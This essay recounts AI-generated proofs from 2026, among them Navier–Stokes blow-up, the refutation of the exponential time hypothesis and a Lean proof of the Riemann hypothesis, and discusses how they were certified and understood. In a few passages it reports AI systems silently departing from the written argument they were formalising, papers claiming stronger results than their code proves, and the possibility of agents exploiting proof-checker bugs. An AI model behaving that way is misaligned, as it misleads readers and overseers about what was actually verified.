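These cases don't show that people learned less because of AI. Experts had understood the proofs of both theorems for years, whereas Scholze's proof was new and even he didn't know why it worked. A fairer test would have an AI system formalise a proof that its author only half understands.

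*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) provides some evidence about the boundaries themselves by comparing AI-written Lean proofs from OpenAI with mathlib. Intermediate claims lengthened 40 per cent of the OpenAI proofs, compared with 13 per cent of those in mathlib. Proofs can also be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. The OpenAI proofs achieved only 31 per cent of the shortening available this way, compared with 73 per cent in mathlib. Mathlib is a demanding comparison because people have spent years polishing it, and a claim that lengthens a proof can still help readers follow it. But the figures agree with what the sphere-packing team found in Gauss's code.

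An AI system could provide some of the benefits of the Liquid Tensor Experiment if asked. It could report every slip it had to repair, or list the properties of a heavy tool that a proof uses and look for a simpler substitute. People can also write a blueprint afterwards, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Making the result clear to people may be the difficult part. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that explaining formal proofs automatically will be much harder than producing them, because an explanation has to suit a particular audience.

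Scholze didn't write the Lean code. He learned from months of questions by people trying to follow his argument. An AI system could ask an author similar questions instead of silently filling the gaps. Commelin's understanding would be harder to reproduce this way, because he gained it gradually by doing the work.

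## AI proofs of autumn 2026 that came with a written argument

In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, people translated a manuscript into Lean while its author answered their questions. In autumn 2026, AI companies released results for which AI systems had written both the paper and the Lean code, sometimes before anyone had read either in full. Lean checks only the code, which may follow a different argument from the paper's, so a successful check does not certify the paper.

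### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that it came with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote this, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text.

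The theorem is also narrower than many experts had hoped. In OpenAI's proof, the fluid blows up under a carefully designed external force, but most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. As Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows a force, so OpenAI did answer the question that Clay had asked. No proof assistant could have caught this, because the gap was between the official statement and what people wanted to know.

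In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared two passages of OpenAI's paper with the closest Lean code and found that neither passage matched (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*).

One lemma is about recovering a function G on the surface of a doughnut from F, its rate of change in a fixed direction. To control m derivatives of G, the paper's version requires control of m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version requires m + 5.

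These numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Undoing the derivative means dividing each wave by a number that may be close to zero, which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by another |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave of frequency k starts with size at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both steps its size is at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, terms of this size have a finite sum, but terms of size 1/|k|² would not. The Lean proof uses 1/|k|⁴, which also gives a finite sum but requires F to have one more bounded derivative.

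The paper's bound is therefore stronger, and the steps above are nearly all of its proof. They look correct, and a mathematician can check them in a few minutes, but Lean hasn't checked them.

The other passage, about pressure, also differs in method. The paper cites a known theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact about the same operators and reaches a bound with an extra quantity in it. Commelin had similarly found an easier substitute for Breen–Deligne resolutions. His team noticed the substitution and used it to simplify the whole proof, whereas OpenAI's paper still gave the old argument.

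### How the code and the text come apart

An AI system that turns a written proof into Lean usually writes some code with the text as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't test whether the code still follows the text. If the text contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues show this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the corrected proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted a translation could easily have believed the original proof.

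Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true. The mismatch makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether blow-up under a force is possible. But it matters to a mathematician who reads the paper to learn the method or cites its lemma with m + 4 derivatives, because that reader has to trust the paper on the same grounds as any other unrefereed paper.

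The three also argue that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. This worst-case result doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to compare with its code. When they asked ChatGPT about the two Navier–Stokes passages, it described each mismatch in under four minutes, though they found checking such answers by hand slow and delicate.

One remedy is to have an AI system write a new paper from the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues reply that somebody would then have to check the new paper against both the code and the original paper. The check against the code is necessary, but a new paper that is faithful to the code would be enough, without the original, for a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true.

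OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied. It could point out that it described the Lean code as formalizing the "results" in its paper, not the arguments. This would be a fair defence of the different method used for the pressure estimate, but not of the lemma about derivatives, which is a result in the paper and which the Lean code proves only in a weaker form.

### Did OpenAI's proof spoil the problem?

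Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao publicly worried that a solution of this kind, generated largely by AI, would leave the problem solved but no longer useful as a source of ideas. He pointed out that settling the problem would do little for weather forecasting, because people already know from experience how well fluid simulations work. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the new ideas needed to solve it, and AI tools could have helped to find those ideas and prepare the next advances.

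Later events only partly support Tao. OpenAI's system had built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed with pencil and paper over several years, so specialists already knew the general strategy. Howlett reports that by 18 September three mathematicians had proved that the method can never produce blow-up without an external force. They understood the method well enough to find its limits, but they may have learned it from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. In November two other mathematicians used AI to prove blow-up without a force, by a different route. The problem therefore continued to produce mathematics, though not in the way Tao had hoped.

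Just before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster described their own proof of blow-up for a fluid without friction. They had also used AI and Lean and started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. According to Gamburd, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour. Thurston said specialists share proofs this way. It requires someone who understands the proof and is available to talk.

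### The 3-SAT algorithm

Computer scientists worked through one of the October results much faster. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis: for some fixed number c above zero, perhaps a very small one, every method needs at least 2 to the power cn steps.

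In late October 2026 OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof showing that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time. Leaving out constants, it is 2 to the power

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. But it shrinks so slowly that, with base-2 logarithms, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables and reaches 0.13 only when n has about 3,000 digits. The algorithm matters for theory but won't help anyone solve actual puzzles.

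Any fraction that shrinks to zero, however slowly, is enough to refute the hypothesis. A proof can therefore give up some speed and omit whatever was needed only for that speed. By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best running time. Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. OpenAI's own Lean proof also establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but the difference doesn't affect the main conclusion.

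Anthropic released a separate refutation at almost the same time. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and that Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The page that hosts the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. According to their statement about AI, quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, try out definitions and sketch proofs, but the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. By then Siggy (2026), in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was outlining the argument on a blog that isn't only about mathematics.

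People also quickly saw the result's limits. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, and you can translate it into 3-SAT, but Computational Complexity explains that such translations create too many variables. A natural translation needs a variable for each statement like "city 7 comes twelfth", or 2,500 variables for 50 cities. Even if a 3-SAT algorithm reduced the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables, it would need about 2²⁵⁰ steps, while the best known method for the travelling-salesman problem needs roughly 2⁵⁰.

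The abilities that Avigad counts as understanding include adapting an argument and using it elsewhere. By that standard, at least a few specialists understood the refutation within days. They had some advantages over readers of the Navier–Stokes proof, since the result left room for simplification and the shortest proofs were very short. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof when he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

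### Faster sums and shortest paths

The autumn's AI results also concern two problems that computers can already solve fairly quickly. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A good method is to sort the list and then, for each number, search inwards from both ends for a pair that cancels it, which takes about n² steps. A related problem, finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network of n points, takes about n³ steps by the usual method. Many computer scientists thought that neither exponent could be lowered.

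Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes written two years earlier on why people believed these exponents were the best possible. At the time, the author could offer only a personal opinion and the fact that many people had failed to find a faster method. Nobody could explain why a faster method should be impossible. The author now calls the notes dated and assumes that the recent proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic are correct.

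The same notes describe connections that people had already found between problems. Some 15 to 20 problems are tied to 3SUM, so that a fast method for one gives a fast method for the rest, and about as many are tied to shortest paths in the same way. Specialists can therefore extend a faster method for one problem to all the problems tied to it without first understanding why the method works.

### The rest of the October papers

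On 6 October OpenAI released 712 papers at once. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine, which counted 377 results and reported that most of them came from a single prompt. Many readers complained that the papers were badly written.

Fortnow answers them in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) by pointing out that people write messy proofs too. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the proof, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

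Fortnow also recalls a remark by the computer scientist Noam Nisan that a badly written proof can teach you more, because you have to work out the details yourself. That may be true of one important manuscript, but few people will do that work for each of several hundred. Fortnow is more hopeful about asking an AI system for help with a hard step, and thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does.

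A formal proof doesn't show which steps need explaining. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow considers a short classical proof about randomised algorithms. One step is that a computer can quickly evaluate a formula made of simple operations on strings of bits. This is so obvious that he left it out of his 2025 write-up, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. The Lean proof must also treat short inputs separately, because the main estimate fails for them. An expert reading for the idea would skip both parts.

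About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, and by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of those without any because of a sign error, according to Xena. The retractions are a good argument for formal checking, but readers still have to find out what Lean checked. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

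### Measuring how AI systems organise a proof

Aryal, who compared OpenAI's Lean proofs with mathlib, tried to measure how well the proofs are organised. He compiled 96 of OpenAI's 524 Lean projects, chosen at random and containing about 36,000 theorems. He then examined the full derivations that Lean's kernel checks, not the instructions in the source files.

The measurement relies on a theorem that Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s. Mathematicians often prove an intermediate claim and then use it several times. Gentzen showed that you can always remove such claims by copying their proofs to wherever they are used. The resulting proof may be enormously longer, but it proves the same theorem.

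Naming a claim is worthwhile only if it saves more steps than it adds. By Aryal's count, if a claim has a ten-step proof and you use it three times, naming it saves 20 steps of copying and adds four, so it is worth keeping. If you use it only once, naming it saves nothing.

For each proof, Aryal calculated the length with every intermediate claim removed, then how much the author's useful claims shorten it and how much a program could shorten it by naming every repeated piece that is worth naming. Suppose the version without claims has 400 steps, the author's claims reduce it to 200, and the program reduces it to 100. The author halved the length once and the program halved it twice, so the author achieved 50 per cent of the available compression. Aryal added up these halvings over all the proofs in each collection.

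| Lean proofs | Share of compression achieved | Same, for proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing (Gauss) | 14% | 33% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison. Lean has automatic procedures for routine tasks such as arithmetic, and they generate long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author can reorganise. These procedures are used in 21 per cent of OpenAI's proofs and 4 per cent of mathlib's. Leaving those proofs out narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The human research projects, which are less polished than mathlib, then come close to mathlib, though Aryal had only 11 of them, from two efforts.

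Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote Aryal's programs under his direction. He tested them against mathematical laws that any correct measurement must obey. One law at first seemed to fail for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which led him to find two errors in the program.

The savings behind these percentages are small. On average, the best naming would shorten an OpenAI proof without claims by about 8 per cent, and OpenAI's system achieved a little over 2 per cent. For mathlib, the figures are just under 3 per cent and about 2 per cent. OpenAI's useful claims therefore save about as much as mathlib's, but more removable repetition remains in its proofs.

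Repetition is some evidence about understanding, because a person who notices that two steps are the same will usually prove the step once. But Aryal's method counts only exact repeats. It gives no credit for a general lemma that covers several different cases, though a mathematician's best lemma is often of this kind. It also gives no credit for claims used only once, which make up 74 per cent of the intermediate claims in mathlib.

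A program could also raise the score without improving anyone's understanding, and researchers already train models to shorten formal proofs. Aryal did not measure the papers that came with OpenAI's code, and a clear paper can accompany a poorly organised formal proof, particularly if the two use different arguments.

### Tao's three November results

On 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were. All three came with Lean proofs, so the order reflects how much of each proof people could read and explain.

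He put first a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that a fluid without friction can blow up with no external force. They used AI heavily but wrote a paper that people can read. Bastounis and colleagues report that OpenAI announced a similar result in September. They expected the accompanying AI-written paper to differ substantially from the Lean code.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of blow-up without a force for the Navier–Stokes equations came next. Most specialists had wanted this version. Tao calls the paper "technically human-readable" and thinks it still needs a proper write-up, but its strategy is clear. A computer first finds a flow that almost satisfies the equations and almost repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution with the same behaviour lies close to this flow. Specialists had thought this strategy might work, so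 they already had a framework for the details.

Alpöge's enormous proof of a general form of the Riemann hypothesis came last, and he had released it only in Lean. Torres points out that such a proof can't have the mismatch found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, because there is no written argument to compare with the code. Tao expected mathematicians to take some time to digest the proof, but noted that they could at least ask a human author about it.

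## The Riemann hypothesis, proved in Lean before anyone could explain it

The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Tao ranked its proof as the least digested. Levent Alpöge hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics the proof uses when he released it on 20 November 2026, and volunteers had certified it by the next day.

### The hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, in a paper on how often prime numbers occur. He worked with the zeta function:

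ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, a real part plus a multiple of i. The sum has a finite value when the real part of s is greater than 1, and Riemann extended the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and every other zero has a real part between 0 and 1 (Evans, 2025, *The Riemann Hypothesis and other unsolved problems*). The hypothesis is that this real part is always ½. Riemann wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof "after some fleeting vain attempts".

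The zeros matter because they control how regularly the primes occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual estimate is too high by 38,263, which is small compared with the square root of a trillion, a million. A single zero with real part 0.8 would eventually cause errors that grow roughly like x⁰·⁸, much faster than √x. If the hypothesis is true, no such zero exists. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

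Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7.

### Four pages and 17 million lines

Alpöge, a number theorist who went from the Harvard Society of Fellows to Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17.4 million lines, written with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. There was no paper. Alpöge had generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but he thought it would be wrong to post something so unreadable. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either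 larger or smaller than ½.

In the note, he writes that as a student he had secretly planned to attack the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. In autumn 2026 he had a simpler problem in which two different ideas worked together, and he steered the search towards a similar situation for the zeta function. From there, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. Claude proposed studying primes up to x with a chain of about √x constructions called theta lifts, and its choice of that length impressed him more than any of its other suggestions.

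The note ends with a timeline that starts on 6 October, but Claude compiled it. Alpöge warns that where Claude is the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary, which might make no sense. He also says he has little command of automorphic forms on large symmetry groups, which are central to the proof. Automorphic forms are functions that stay the same, or change in a simple way, under a large collection of symmetries. He expected much shorter arguments to follow quickly and promised to write the proof up properly.

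### Buzzard's four criteria

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four criteria for trusting a Lean proof. The formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the resulting derivation must be valid. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, addresses each criterion and certifies that the proof meets all four.

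The formal statement was already in mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so Alpöge and Claude had no opportunity to choose a convenient definition. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. The natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the list of trivial zeros correctly starts at −2. The statement excludes s = 1 because every function in Lean has a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, counts the people who wrote this statement years earlier among the proof's real referees.

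Compiling the archive took a lot of computing but little thought. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors on the day of the release. Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT who edits a number theory journal, ran the checks with help from Claude Code. Dozens of other people also compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof.

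To check whether the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only mathlib. Two independent programs then compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's archive. This guards against a library giving a familiar name to an easier statement, whether deliberately or by accident.

Sutherland also listed the three axioms that the theorem depends on, all standard in mathlib. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. If the proof had contained a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, the list would have included a fourth axiom.

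Finally, by the evening of 20 November, three independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two of them, nanoda and con-leche, worked from an export of about 62 gigabytes, which contains only the steps of the proof and no programs, so malicious code in the archive couldn't interfere. nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The third, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one module at a time. It initially stopped on five modules that exceeded its step limit, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't read one kind of definition in the proof, so he had to use a newer one.

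### Bugs in the checkers

Proof checkers mattered more than usual in 2026 because people had lost some confidence in them. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years hardly anyone found a serious bug in Lean's kernel. In 2026 the number of bugs found rose sharply, both there and in other Lean checkers and proof assistants, which he attributes to AI models. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent asked to prove a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but nobody could have read 17 million lines to make sure.

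Running several independent checkers guards against programming mistakes, but they all implement the same logic, so they would all miss a flaw in the logic itself. Breitner therefore wanted a checker guaranteed never to accept a false statement. On 30 July, he described a first design to Claude. The program would translate each step into set theory and justify it there. For example, whenever it replaced one expression with another, it would also prove that both stand for the same set. The program could eventually handle a sizeable part of mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow to be practical, so he abandoned it.

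con-leche, which he created later that autumn, comes with a proof about the checker itself. Someone has to establish only once that the program never accepts a bad derivation, and afterwards it can run at full speed. Gonthier had done something similar for the four-colour theorem when he proved that his test for reducible configurations never gives a wrong positive answer. Another checker, con-ron, has the same kind of guarantee, and both accepted Alpöge's proof. Both guarantees assume that set theory is consistent.

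The certification establishes that the Riemann hypothesis, as mathlib states it, follows from Lean's three axioms. The result could be wrong only if set theory were inconsistent or all of the checks had failed together, and nobody has given a good reason to suspect either. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that the archive counts as a proof, but they are disputing what proofs are for. The checks do not show why the zeros lie on the line, or whether the definitions inside the archive mean what their names suggest.

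### A condition that is always true

A critic named Nielsen read the archive from the main theorem downwards and found some odd definitions. The archive defines one condition, meant to express something about geometry, as "True", so every object satisfies it. It also contains a stricter version that the proof never uses. Some of the geometric objects are degenerate, and some equations hold only because one side is a copy of the other. Nielsen concluded that the archive proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

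Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, uses a small example to argue that it does not. Suppose a certificate for a number n has two entries. The first is true for every n, and the second states that n = 2 + 3. If you can fill in the certificate for 5, you have proved that 5 = 2 + 3, because that is the second entry. The first entry adds nothing to the proof, but it doesn't invalidate it. Similarly, a trivial fact in a long derivation can be useless, but it can't make a false conclusion follow. The kernel would not have accepted a proof that "the Riemann hypothesis equals itself" as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the two statements are different.

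Schiller then examined the archive, which took 52 hours to compile on a machine with 20 processor cores. A program listed the 1,478,219 items that the main theorem's proof mentions, directly or indirectly. The list included the always-true condition but not the demanding version, so Nielsen had the facts right. Schiller then looked at how the proof uses the condition. The proof creates a certificate that the condition holds and reads it in two places, each time only to copy it into another certificate. The program found no step that draws a conclusion from it.

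The program can miss some uses, as Schiller showed by testing it on a small artificial proof. Schiller also doesn't know why the certificate is there or whether anybody could remove it, and doesn't claim to understand the mathematics. None of this weakens the answer to Nielsen, which depends only on how derivations work. But Nielsen's discovery matters to anyone who wants to learn from the archive, because a reader who trusted the names would have wrongly thought that a geometric condition played a role at this point.

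### The argument in outline

Several people have since traced the main ideas. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the fullest account, about 700 pages long. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes the proof as one hard estimate followed by two steps that specialists understand well.

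The estimate is about "inert" primes. If you allow i, the square root of −1, as a number, some primes factor and others don't. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), but 3, 7 and 11 have no such factors, so they are inert. The proof uses the square root of −d for certain primes d, and again about half of all primes are inert. Each inert prime p up to x gets the weight

2 log p × (1/p − 1/x)

and some of its powers get similar weights. The total is close to log x plus a constant. Call the difference R(x), which is positive when the inert primes up to x contribute more than expected. The hard estimate is that R(x) is never much larger than 1/√x. More exactly, for any small positive number δ, R(x) is at most a constant times x^(−½+δ) once x is large enough. (To cover all the Dirichlet L-functions, Liu counts only primes in a suitable arithmetic progression.)

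This bounds R(x) only from above, but that is enough to prove the hypothesis. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to R(x), and the larger the zero's real part, the taller the wave. A zero with real part 0.8 would add a wave of height roughly x^(−0.2), which is far above the bound for large x. Since the wave rises as well as falls, it would push R(x) past the bound, so no such zero can exist. The zeros are also symmetric about real part ½, so a zero with real part 0.3 would imply another with real part 0.7. Ruling out zeros to the right of ½ therefore rules out those to the left.

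R(x) also contains waves from a second function that depends on d, and these could cancel the wave from the zero. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) uses a standard tool, the quadratic large sieve, to find a d for which they do not cancel it. The paper also shows that it is enough to consider R(x) at fourth powers, such as 16, 81 or 256.

Showing that there can't be too many inert primes is much harder. The basic idea is that a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than its divisors. For example, no positive number below a million is divisible by 2¹⁰, 3⁶ and 5, because their product is over 3.7 million. Alpöge's timeline includes an early form of the idea, dated 9 October. Repeatedly differentiating a theta function produces certain numbers that are divisible by high powers of every inert prime. If you know how large such a number can be, and that it isn't zero, you get an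 upper limit on how many inert primes there are, but no lower limit.

The number in the actual proof is a determinant that measures the volume spanned by a large set of vectors. The lengths of the vectors give an upper bound on this volume, just as the area of a parallelogram is at most the product of its two sides. Arithmetic gives a lower bound. Comparing the two bounds gives an upper bound on R(x), but with a single theta lift it is much too high.

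Alpöge looked for a remedy in the work of Sergei Stepanov, who found an elementary proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The analogue concerns the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000, it has at most 1,000 roots, so there are at most 1,000 solutions. But if each solution is a tenfold root, as 0 is for x¹⁰, there are at most 100. A polynomial's derivatives show how many times each root counts, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly.

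The chain of theta lifts takes the place of these repeated roots. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into a form for another. With a chain of m lifts, the excess of inert primes counts m times in Liu's comparison of the two volumes, while the errors stay small. So m × R(x) is at most a very small power of x. If m is about √x, as Claude suggested, dividing by m gives the upper bound the proof needs.

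Most of Liu's 700 pages go into proving this ceiling. Proving the lower limit on the volume takes about 230 pages, after another 100 on tools from the theory of Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to equations. The final argument from the ceiling to the zeros takes seven pages.

### Sernau's shorter Lean proof

Volunteers began to shrink the archive almost immediately. By 25 November, about two hundred people had helped cut it from 17.4 million lines to 14.6 million. That same day Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times shorter than the original. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. By the next day the 76,000-line version had passed all the checks that Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, including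 a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Pruned or Rewritten?*, asked whether the volunteers could have got this far by deleting code that the proof didn't need. They traced everything that the main theorems depend on in the volunteers' version, and found that deleting the rest would have saved only 2.8 per cent. The community's new main version, based on Sernau's readable edition, contains 26,018 definitions and theorems. Only 47 of them match one in the old version by name and statement, and nine of those had to match because they state the results to be proved.

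So a dependency list shows what a particular proof uses, but not what the theorem needs. The old proof used nearly all of its code, yet the new one has less than 3 per cent as much. It has about a thirtieth as many definitions and theorems, and their average length is still between 13 and 14 lines. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that nobody has said publicly how Sernau's group did the rewriting. For a reader it is a new text, and most of what the volunteers had learned about the old files doesn't carry over line by line.

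Sernau and his colleagues don't claim that anyone understands the proof. They write in the project's introduction that it "has passed machine checks only" and that "No mathematician has read it through".

### Accounts for human readers

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and calls it a working draft. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper bound on the weighted prime sum, in the style of classical number theory. It reduces that bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses rather than proving it. Because these are stated in classical terms, a specialist can now work on one without reading the archive. The guide also works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

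Holtz's paper, which draws on Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide, followed on 2 December. Its derivation is short because it also stops before the hard estimate. Holtz rewrites what is left to prove in a simpler form, on a single space of vectors, and states that the paper doesn't derive the necessary bound. Holtz explains why a ceiling on inert primes would force the zeros onto the line, but not why the ceiling holds.

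Liu fills that gap with a much longer text of 700 pages, which follows Sernau's arrangement of the proof but relies only on results from the existing literature, not on the Lean code. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking. Lean has certified the theorem but not this text, so a mathematician who wants to rely on a particular step still has to read it. Liu thanks one reader, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error.

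On 29 November Liu and the AI company AxiomMath separately released proofs of a further extension, to zeta functions for certain larger number systems. Both proofs use theta lifts and determinants, but they reach the extension by quite different routes. Avigad counts the ability to adapt a proof as part of understanding it, and these adaptations appeared within nine days of the original proof's release. But it is hard to know whose understanding they show when AI systems do part of the reasoning.

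Many mathematicians wanted someone to explain the proof to them in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist there. The Lean community had certified the theorem ten days earlier, so they had little need for reassurance that it was true.

### How much of the difficulty is length?

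The proof's length barely hindered certification, since a program with enough memory could check all 17 million lines in a few minutes. For people, the length was an obvious obstacle. Within five days, Sernau's version had cut the proof by more than 99 per cent, to 76,000 lines of Lean, but his group still couldn't name a mathematician who had read it through. That may soon change, since a few days is not long to read that much Lean. But the Lean proof from the Liquid Tensor Experiment was longer than Sernau's version, and some of the people involved could explain it well because they had written it themselves.

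An earlier result about the zeta function was much easier to digest. In the summer of 2026 an internal version of Claude proved that more than 67.25 per cent of the nontrivial zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning not repeated. On 2 September, in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, Lamzouri (2026) described that argument as technically intricate, with a main mechanism that wasn't immediately clear. Lamzouri replaced all the matrix arguments with one inequality, after which a known theorem about the spacing of zeros applied directly. The new proof is shorter and easier to understand because Lamzouri recognised that familiar mathematics could supply most of the argument.

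Nobody has yet found a similar shortcut for the hard estimate in Alpöge's proof. Without one, 700 pages is long but not hopeless. Fukui mentions that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed more than 1,200 pages to close one gap in the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians had announced as complete two decades earlier.

The range of mathematics in the proof may be a bigger problem than its length. The proof combines theta lifts, Galois representations and classical estimates for primes, and an expert in one of these may know little about the others. Thurston had the same difficulty when he explained his proof to topologists and analysts at Bowdoin College, but he understood all the parts himself.

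## Should a result count before a person can explain it?

The day after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it and congratulated him, although nobody could yet explain why it worked. Three months earlier, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) had proposed a rule under which such a proof is incomplete.

The argument over that rule mixes three questions: whether we know the theorem is true, whether the certified object is a proof, and who deserves credit. Someone can be sure the Riemann hypothesis is true and still think nobody has earned the prize for it.

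### Tao's rule

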